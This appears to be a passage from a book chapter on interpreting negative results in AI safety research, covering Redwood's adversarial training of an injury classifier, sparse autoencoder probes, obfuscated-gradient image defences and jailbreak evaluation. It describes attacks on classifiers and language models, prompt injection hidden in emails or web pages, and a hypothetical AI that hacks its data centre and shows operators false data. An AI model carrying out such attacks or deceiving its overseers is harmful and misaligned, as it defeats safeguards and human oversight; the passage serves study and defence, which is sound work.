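- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

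Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to find a snippet that fooled the original classifier and 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The 95% interval for the increase without the tool was 1.5 to 3.5 times, so there is little doubt that the training slowed this sort of attack. Judged only on that claim, the project was at least a partial success.

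The researchers also had good evidence that their filter didn't make the stories worse. They set the classifier so cautiously that it rejected more than half of the language model's proposed sentences. Human raters still preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, plus or minus 0.67 points, where 50% means no loss of quality. The team had decided to accept a setting only if the lower end of the interval stayed above 48%. This is effectively one half of an equivalence test, because the team chose a loss that would matter and then ruled out one that large.

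The evidence about ordinary stories was much weaker. The team collected 100,033 new snippets without trying to fool the classifier, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training had not affected performance on ordinary snippets.

Each classifier missed only two injuries, too few to compare their miss rates precisely. If the team had tested each classifier on a separate sample, those counts would have been compatible with anything from a fourteenfold fall in the miss rate to a fourteenfold rise. The team used the same snippets for both, which makes the comparison a little more precise. The test does show that neither classifier was likely to miss more than about seven injuries per 100,000 snippets, which would be good enough for many products. But the team was aiming for much lower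 rates, and for that purpose the comparison was inconclusive.

Ziegler and colleagues would have needed roughly 2.4 million snippets to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from two misses per 100,000 snippets to one. They had estimated that labelling 30,000 snippets cost about $10,000, so this test would have cost around $800,000. They called for better ways to measure very rare failures.

### The team changes its verdict

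Redwood's first announcement presented the project as progress towards safer AI. One reader asked whether the method had really worked. The reader had hoped for something that would make attacks many orders of magnitude harder, and a doubling seemed small by comparison. In August 2022, Ziegler said in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". He expected other kinds of attack to still work.

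In September 2022 the team published a follow-up saying that the tone of the first announcement had been too positive, and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They also added a note to the original saying so. They had fallen well short of their goal, but they didn't think they had demonstrated a negative result, because poor choices in their own training process could explain the failure.

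A larger test set would not have solved this second problem. A single clear failure was enough to show that the researchers' classifier was not robust. But their evidence about adversarial training as a technique was inconclusive, because they had tried only one version of it and had found faults in that version. A project can therefore produce a conclusive result about one system without settling whether the technique works.

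The follow-up reported two new findings. The first was that the classifier had not learned to recognise examples written to fool it, despite being trained on about 6,000 of them. When the team used an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the very cautious one, the classifier judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples to be harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most examples of this kind.

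The second finding was a much worse failure than the contractors usually found. In about 40 minutes, a researcher used the rewriting tool to produce a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass even the cautious filter.

The team suspected several causes. The classifier had only 304 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and was probably too small to learn much from so few examples. Most of those examples were also borderline, because contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They wrote about vague or implied injuries, so few of the examples involved explosions. The team had also updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same few tricks.

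This last point also casts doubt on the doubled attack times. The researchers thought the classifier might have learned to recognise text written with their tool and flag it more readily. If so, the contractors' usual method would take longer, but the classifier would be no better at detecting injuries in other text. More frequent updates might have forced contractors to find new methods until their examples looked like ordinary stories.

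### Incompetence and misaligned aims

The team also came to think it had chosen the wrong task. If a story says that a pianist will never play again, a weak model may miss the implication that somebody has hurt her hands. It would then let the sentence through even if it were, in the team's phrase, "trying its best". Such errors come from a lack of ability, and a larger model would probably make fewer of them.

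Redwood was more worried about a system that understands what it is doing and does harm because training has given it the wrong aims. One of the team's examples was an AI that hacks into the data centre it runs on and shows the operators false data to make everything look normal. Only a very capable system could do this. Reducing accidental failures by using a bigger model would have improved the project's measured results but taught the team little about such systems.

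The researchers proposed two changes that might bring the task closer to the real problem. They could count an injury only if the new sentence described it vividly, and they could train the story-writing model itself instead of filtering its output. A weak model would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill. A model with that skill should also be able to learn to avoid such descriptions. The researchers admitted that it might not work out so neatly.

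In the paper, Ziegler and colleagues had been less hopeful about scale. They expected larger models to do substantially better but thought researchers would still be in much the same position, because even the best models of 2022 failed to understand many things that people understand.

### Was the failure predictable?

In 2023 a group of anonymous critics argued that Redwood should have expected this result. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried for almost a decade to make models robust to attack, with poor results. On one standard image benchmark, the best classifier got fewer than half the pictures right when an attacker could make barely visible changes to them. Redwood's problem was harder because attackers could write anything they liked. The critics thought the team could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of the earlier research and talking to specialists.

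Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that people could tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project that fails. Many of his most successful projects were ones people had advised him against because they expected failure, and if those projects had failed, the same people could have said it was obvious. He thought Redwood had picked an interesting problem but had been too slow to notice that its approach wasn't working. He also pointed out that the project was a success by academic standards, since a leading conference had accepted the paper.

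Steinhardt had advised Redwood on its next attempt, so he was not a neutral observer, but his account of that work partly supports the critics. The team spent several months on simpler tasks, made less progress than it wanted and gave up. He thought it should have been able to make that decision in one or two months, and that unfamiliarity with earlier research had caused some of the delay. The critics agreed that the choice of problem had not been the mistake, and said the team lacked a new approach to it.

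Steinhardt is right that hindsight makes failures look obvious, but the poor record of earlier defences was public before Redwood began, and it was a good reason to expect difficulty. That record doesn't make the project a demonstrated negative result, because the classification depends on what the experiment ruled out. A correct prediction that a project will fail is evidence about the forecaster and the project's odds. How much the failure of a badly run project should lower confidence in a technique depends instead on why it failed.

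### Adversarial training since then

Later experiments give some support to the idea that Redwood's model was too small. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2024) tested models with about 8 million to 14 billion parameters against various attacks, and trained some of them on the attacks that succeeded. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, but training on each example took more computing power. Size alone was not a reliable defence. On a spam-detection task, some models with several billion parameters were more vulnerable to attack than one with 124 million.

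Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. When both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker's success rate rose at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. If that trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computing power than defending them, but this is an extrapolation from models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

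Better evidence supports Redwood's suspicion that a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 that had been hardened with earlier forms of adversarial training. GCG, which adds computer-generated text to a request, succeeded against these models at most 9% of the time. A different attack succeeded between 77% and 94% of the time. It starts with a harmful answer and uses a language model that can fill in any part of a text to write a natural-sounding request that would lead to that answer.

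Hu and colleagues then used prompts produced this way as training data. They tested 100 harmful requests, counting a request as successful if any of their five attacks worked. The new training reduced the success rate to 36%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. The 95% interval for that 41-point gap is roughly 28 to 54 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. On a second model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, the rate fell to 18%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

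These are partial successes, since many of the requests still got through. The comparison is also somewhat biased toward the new method, because it was trained on prompts from the same kind of attack that had succeeded against the other methods. But it also worked well against several attacks not used in its training, including one in which another language model keeps rewording the request.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. The model resisted 78% of the fill-in attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each harmful request, 46% after training on a single effective prompt, and 39% after training on the 16 least effective. This fits Redwood's belief that it had trained its classifier on too many borderline cases.

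The training also made the models less willing to answer harmless requests. On a test of this, Llama's score fell from 66% to 46%, and Qwen's from 75% to 46%. Earlier forms of adversarial training had lowered Llama's score by about as much, so the extra protection brought no further loss on that model. But compared with having no defence, the technique partly succeeded against attacks and had a harmful effect on ordinary use, and a single label would leave out one of these results.

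AI companies now use adversarial training without expecting it to eliminate failures. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google used it to defend Gemini 2.5 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. The developers trained the model on successful attacks paired with safe responses. They used different software tools in training and testing to check that the model had learned something more general than which tools to distrust. They also kept other safeguards in place.

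The same researchers found that a failed attack can be as inconclusive as a failed defence. They tried three attacks on each of eight other defences, with and without adapting the attack to the defence. The adapted version did worse in eight of the 24 cases, and the researchers suspect that the defences had merely made it harder for the attacking program to tell whether it was getting closer to succeeding. Someone who had tried only the adapted attacks might have concluded that those defences were stronger than they were.

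OpenAI takes a similar approach with the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses before criminals can use them. According to ITPro, the company keeps training new versions of the agent against this attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently succeed. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). It uses newly discovered attacks as training data, whereas they would have counted against Redwood's original goal.

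## Failing to beat a simpler method: sparse autoencoders

Redwood's classifier missed a goal its makers had set, but a technique can also fail by doing a job less well than a simpler method. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for the concepts inside a language model, with a much simpler method. The simpler method did better, and the team made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

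### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry usually responds to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model can represent more concepts than it has entries by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread across many entries. Any short piece of text involves only a few concepts, so its activations should be roughly the sum of a few directions.

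A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that tries to recover those directions. It works in two steps:

1. The encoder converts the activations x into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. The entries of z are called latents. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B might have 73,728 of them, with a hundred or so active on any one token.
2. The decoder has a fixed direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.

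In symbols:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The W's are tables of weights, the b's are offsets, and f sets negative values to zero. Training needs no labels. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, the standard method adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents' values multiplied by a constant, λ. Suppose λ is 0.01, and two latents with values of 1.5 and 0.5 rebuild the activations with an error of 0.05. The loss is then 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. Ten latents whose values add up to 8 might rebuild the activations perfectly, but their loss would be 0.08, so training favours the less accurate reconstruction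 that uses fewer latents. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the largest few latents.

To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually show a second language model the passages that activate it most and ask what the passages have in common. Early autoencoders had latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge and increased its activation, which made the chatbot bring the bridge into every answer.

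Researchers hoped that the way to rebuild a model's activations from the fewest parts would be to use the same parts as the model itself, even though nothing in the loss refers to concepts. An autoencoder would then provide something like a dictionary of the model's concepts, including ones nobody had thought to look for. Developers could use it to investigate strange behaviour or catch a model that was only pretending to share their aims. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science.

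Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check an autoencoder's dictionary against. Researchers mostly measured progress by how well an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of latents, which might have little to do with whether anyone understood the model better.

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe answers one question about the activations, such as whether a prompt is about sport. Someone collects examples with the answers attached, runs the model on them, and trains the probe to give each activation a weight. The probe then converts the weighted sum into a probability:

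p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b an offset. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it takes very little compute. But people have to know what they are looking for and supply labelled examples of it.

A probe can take an autoencoder's latents as input instead of the raw activations, so researchers can compare the two kinds of probe directly. People can inspect a probe that uses only a few latents, since each latent has a description. Researchers also expected such a probe to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, because it would draw on a handful of meaningful concepts rather than thousands of activations.

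### DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with a task as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already help with easier tasks. They wanted a downstream task, one that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

The 4,046 training examples included both harmful requests and harmless instructions. The team added jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful requests. It also disguised some harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The team then tested the probes out of distribution on another 3,850 examples, which came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

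The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The results on Gemma 2 9B were:

| What the probe reads | Prompts like the training data | Out-of-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The full activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One latent | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the full probe, though the best single latent came close in some cases |
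| About 20 latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the full probe |

The probes with few latents did nearly as well as the ordinary probe on familiar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar prompts and the probes with few latents to do better on unfamiliar ones.

DeepMind had trained the autoencoders on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chatbot's replies, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversation. Fine-tuning them on real conversations closed only about half the gap to the full probe. Training new autoencoders from scratch on conversations worked about as well, and adding the probe's own training prompts to the mix made no significant difference.

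The autoencoders also lost relevant information. When the team trained a full linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its out-of-distribution AUROC dropped by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. With the original autoencoders, the probe misranked about one pair of prompts in 20, compared with about one in 1,000 when trained on the original activations.

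Two features of the comparison worked against autoencoders. The linear probe was so close to perfect that nothing could have beaten it by a useful margin. The researchers had also used an autoencoder to improve the data for both methods. One of its best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, and a linear probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned them. Neither feature explains why the probes with few latents did worse on unfamiliar prompts, where they were supposed to have the advantage.

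### Early gains disappear against stronger baselines

A failure on one task might only show that the task suits autoencoders badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others were harder, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page.

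The researchers asked whether autoencoders would help someone who already had good tools. Those tools were five standard methods applied to raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that scored best on a validation set and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes, which used 16 or 128 latents, added to the options. Picking the winner on the test data would have made autoencoders look better than they were, because with enough variants one will score well by chance.

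With plenty of good data, the procedure picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected little benefit there, so it also tested four more difficult conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** one answer made up anything from 5% to 95% of the examples.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training labels were wrong.
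- **Covariate shift:** the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example because they were in another language.

Sparse autoencoders did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the conditions. In the last two conditions, the validation data was a poor guide to the test data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, which generally did better.

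A latent can be less general than its description suggests, as one case of covariate shift showed. The task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a latent that seemed to represent that phrase scored 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French ones.

Most of one apparent gain for autoencoder probes came from reading the whole prompt, which doesn't require an autoencoder. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, instead of reading only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues adopted this method, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still read only the last token. When they added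 a baseline that learned which tokens to pay attention to, the share fell to 8.7%.

The team also used autoencoders to look for faults in datasets, and simpler methods found the same kinds of faults. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent repeatedly responded to sentences that were labelled "grammatical" but contained errors. Logistic regression found the same kind of mistake. In another dataset, the team used a latent to discover that text written by AI tended to end in a full stop and human text in a space. They could also discover this without an autoencoder, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most to punctuation. On the mislabelled sentences in the grammar data, however, the single latent did considerably better than logistic regression. Autoencoders were also more convenient, because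 descriptions of many latents were already available online.

Researchers usually put more effort into a new method they are designing than into the baseline it is compared with. Kantamneni and colleagues say some of their early conclusions favoured sparse autoencoders until they put comparable effort into the baselines. A weak baseline can therefore make a negative result for a new method look like a success, and someone who reads only that the method "outperformed the baseline" can't tell whether this has happened.

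### How separate results became a judgement on a research line

DeepMind also cited work on two other uses of autoencoders. One was unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell and colleagues had tried fixing the values of latents related to biological weapons, but this worked less well than existing methods. Their set-up later became part of a standard test for autoencoders.

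The other was steering, which means changing a model's output by editing its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made the final score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering, or at detecting whether a text contained a concept.

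The DeepMind team thought that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knew which tasks would suit autoencoders. But they also thought that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The successes backed by good comparisons with other methods were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, which programmers use to search text.

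Weak negative results can add up. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that sparse autoencoders are a major advance. If they are, she expects them to beat a strong baseline on half of all reasonable tasks. If they are not, she expects them to do so on a tenth. One failure to beat the baseline lowers her confidence that they are a major advance from 50% to 36%. Four failures lower it to 9%, provided that the results are independent.

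These four studies were not entirely independent. Two members of the DeepMind team also worked on Kantamneni's study, and a third worked on the unlearning study. Since all three had helped develop autoencoders, any bias should have favoured the technique. A more serious concern is that DeepMind, Kantamneni and Wu all relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a collection of autoencoders that DeepMind had released for Gemma 2, so a flaw in it could have produced three of the negative results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their main experiments on Llama 3.1, using autoencoders from a different group.

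DeepMind's conclusion was also limited. The team thought the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, because so large an investment made sense mainly if they were going to transform interpretability. It chose to work on other projects, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. But it said it was not giving up on autoencoders for good and that other people's work on them could still be valuable. The evidence in 2025 was good enough to justify working on something else, but not to show that the technique had no future.

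### What could explain the failure

Smith and colleagues left several explanations open for the result on harmful prompts:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no small set of latents for it. The idea might just be vague and depend on who labelled the prompts, although it is then surprising that a linear probe does so well.
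- The model may use suitable concepts that the autoencoder learned in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the autoencoder altogether.
- The autoencoder may represent misleading patterns in the data just as clearly as the real signal, so that a probe with few latents has no reason to prefer the real one.

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once. Better training might fix distorted or missing concepts, but it would not help if the important ideas never reduce to a few latents. The researchers said it was extremely hard to tell fixable faults from fundamental ones.

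Kantamneni and colleagues tested the last explanation on three of their own tasks. They had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped those that looked accidental. This raised scores on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost on the unfamiliar data. The "living room" latent fits the second explanation better, because the autoencoder had learned an English phrase rather than the idea the task needed. Nobody has shown that the same is true of harmful intent.

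A probing test might also be unfair to autoencoders in principle. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage. Linear probes are hard to beat when researchers have already chosen the question and labelled the examples.

### Known and unknown concepts

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend autoencoders by noting that all the negative results come from tasks where researchers specified the concept in advance, such as detecting harmful intent, removing knowledge of biological weapons, or making a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. Other methods can use that information directly. They argue that autoencoders do better when researchers don't know the concept and are trying to discover it.

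One of their examples is a study of how much attention readers paid to news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted attention, and turned descriptions of those latents into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and people rated them as more helpful. Another example concerns how a model writes rhyming couplets. Using a close relative of autoencoders, researchers saw a "rabbit" feature become active as soon as the model finished a first line ending in "grab it". They then intervened on the model and confirmed that it had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

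Errors in a latent matter less when a researcher uses it only to get an idea, because the researcher can then label the data for the suspected concept and test the idea without the autoencoder. By contrast, if a latent misses half of the prompts it should flag, a detector built on it misses them too.

DeepMind found the question marks in its training data this way, and its team remained enthusiastic about using autoencoders to investigate unexplained behaviour. The team also saw some promise in using them to audit models. Peng and colleagues mention a study that used autoencoders to examine the human preference data used to train chatbots. The study found that the data often favoured toxic answers, which is useful to know before training a model on it.

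The argument is plausible, but Peng and colleagues drew the distinction after seeing which experiments had worked, so the distinction needs new tests. They also acknowledge positive results with known concepts. Discovery needs baselines as much as detection does, since Kantamneni and colleagues eventually found the same dataset faults with ordinary probes. The headline study is better evidence here than the rhyming study because it compared autoencoders with other ways of generating hypotheses.

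Safety researchers need both kinds of tool. A company that wants to block requests for weapons knows what it is looking for and should probably use a probe. But an auditor who suspects a model has some hidden fault may not know which examples to collect to train one.

### Tests and uses in 2026

Some newer results are more favourable to autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought the AxBench researchers had relied on poor descriptions of the latents. They matched latents to the subject tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches that also seemed able to influence the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering then came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting. However, the method uses a large labelled dataset, and the main attraction of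 autoencoders is that they need no labels. Because the method keeps only the best matches, the result also applies only to concepts that the autoencoder already represents well.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that, for detection across eight text-classification datasets, probes on latents and probes on raw activations both scored 92.21. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse code for each input instead of using an encoder, scored higher than both. This suggests that the encoder may cause some of the weakness, and that sparse codes may perform better when found another way.

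Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders recover the true directions underlying activations. They trained four leading designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as seems to happen in real models, all four designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. If autoencoders trained on real models behave in the same way, they may be least reliable for rare concepts.

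The researchers then tested whether autoencoders that had learned very little would score worse on the usual measures. They trained some on real models while keeping each latent's direction close to a random starting point. To test how well the latents could be explained, one copy of a language model wrote descriptions of them, and another copy used the descriptions to predict the latents' activity. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. On editing facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

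However, each direction could still turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to move a good way towards a real concept. With completely fixed directions, the factual-editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62, and the share of variation reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, so normal autoencoders do learn something that random directions lack. But even completely fixed directions could match normal autoencoders on a test of how well a single latent could identify a concept, presumably because some of the 73,728 latents will fit almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. It still weakens many earlier positive results, because they relied on measures like these.

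Research on sparse autoencoders has continued on a large scale since DeepMind's decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 138 studies of their use with language. One system from 2026 removes information about which language a text is in, so that a search can find relevant documents in other languages. Some newer unlearning methods suppress dangerous knowledge only when a prompt seems to call for it, while others change the model's weights permanently. According to the review, a fair comparison of these methods would need to use the same target knowledge and the same attempts to restore it.

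Much of the disagreement still comes from baselines. In one 2026 test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a direction calculated straight from the activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using an autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the autoencoder. They propose experiments that separately vary the autoencoder, how latents are chosen and the intervention method, and that give direct probes and directions the same labels and amount of tuning.

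For now, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. For steering, they recommend trying directions taken from the activations before training an autoencoder. They see a stronger case for autoencoders when researchers want to explore a model or reuse one set of latents for many questions.

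## Classifying by mechanism: how techniques break, and whether they break together

Smith and colleagues listed several possible explanations for their probes' poor results on unfamiliar prompts, but they couldn't tell which were right. By contrast, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) traced the failure of seven image-classifier defences to one mechanism, obfuscated gradients, and other researchers could then check their own work for it.

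### Obfuscated gradients

The defences were meant to protect classifiers from the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues had described. Testers usually search for these altered images by using a gradient to choose which changes to try. The gradient here lists, for each pixel, how fast the classifier's error would grow if that pixel became brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the error by 0.02, the gradient for that pixel is 2.

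A test like this needs an accurate gradient. If the gradient is missing or wrong, the test finds few mistakes and the classifier looks robust, even though images that would fool it still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design causes this problem, and described three ways it can happen.

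A defence produces shattered gradients if it includes a step with no usable gradient, or if numerical errors make the gradient incorrect. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the pixel seems to have no influence. But just above 0.70, another zero becomes a one, and the classifier's answer may change.

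Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence. One defence resized each image by a random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame. A gradient calculated for one size and position can be misleading for the next.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through a very long series of calculations. PixelDefend, for instance, uses an image-generating network to replace each image with a similar one that looks more typical. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing on its way back through these steps, as Bengio and colleagues found in recurrent networks, or it can grow too large to be useful.

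Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Their designers had argued that the defences would withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the limits each paper had set on attackers.

| Defence | What it does | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attacks |
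|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness into ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered, in some versions also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images by their distance from their neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | 0% |
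| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the image with a more typical one | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Does the same with a different image generator | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

These accuracies were measured on different image collections and under different limits on the attacker, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But some of the drops were very large. PixelDefend had reported 46% accuracy under attack, and the best input transformations had kept more than 60%.

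Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy for the combination, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%. The designers had trained the combined network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%, but Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their designers' claims. The original papers reported higher accuracy for several of the failed defences than for these two.

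The scheme fits some cases better than others. Some input transformations produced two of the gradient problems at once. The local intrinsic dimensionality method also failed against attackers who took no account of it, so misleading gradients can't be the whole explanation. Defense-GAN is a stranger case, because a perfect version would have given no protection. It partly survived only because its imperfections hindered the attacker.

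### Warning signs for later researchers

The diagnosis gave other researchers something to look for. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a gradient-based test may have failed:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- Attackers without access to the network do better than attackers with full access.
- The classifier still gets some images right when the attacker can change them without limit.
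- Random changes fool the classifier where the gradient-based attack does not.
- Larger changes to the image don't make the attack more successful.

In each case, an attack that should be stronger does no better than a weaker one, or falls short of a result it should reach easily, which suggests that something is wrong with the attack. Researchers can notice these signs before anyone has invented a better attack, although Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs may not appear in every case.

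The thermometer paper already contained one of these signs. Its network classified 80% of images correctly under a direct attack, but only 67% when the researchers reused adversarial examples made for another network. The direct attack had full access to the network, so it should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the reused examples did.

Carlini, Athalye and others later wrote a guide to testing defences, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The three gradient problems began as a way to sort a few papers whose defences had failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents them as a standard definition, which students learn before they design a defence.

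Obfuscated gradients explain why these defences passed their tests, but not why neural networks are so sensitive to tiny changes in their inputs. Removing the gradient problem from thermometer encoding would make tests of it more reliable, but the network would still need a defence.

### Why language models are harder to diagnose

Carlini is also an author of a much gloomier paper about language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that problems in this area have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. (A 2025 version had the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.)

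With images, everyone could agree that an attack had succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label and no pixel had changed by more than a fixed amount. "Harmful" text has no such definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A safeguard can also score almost perfectly because its filter resembles the judge. Both may then miss the same harmful answers, and the test will not show that they were missed.

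The attacker has no natural limit either. People can write whatever they like, and some studies also let them retrain the model. Automated searches work less well on text because it is made of separate words, which can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Rando and colleagues say that human attackers still find worse failures than automated methods do.

This undermines at least one of the 2018 warning signs, that an attacker without access to an image classifier does better than a program with full access. With a language model, a person typing into a chat window may do better than the program whatever safeguard the developer has used, so the same result is weak evidence about that safeguard.

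Reproducing a failure can be difficult too. Companies update many leading models without announcing what changed. If an attack stops working, an outside researcher may not know whether the company fixed the underlying weakness, added a filter or blocked that particular wording. These explanations would put the failure in different classes.

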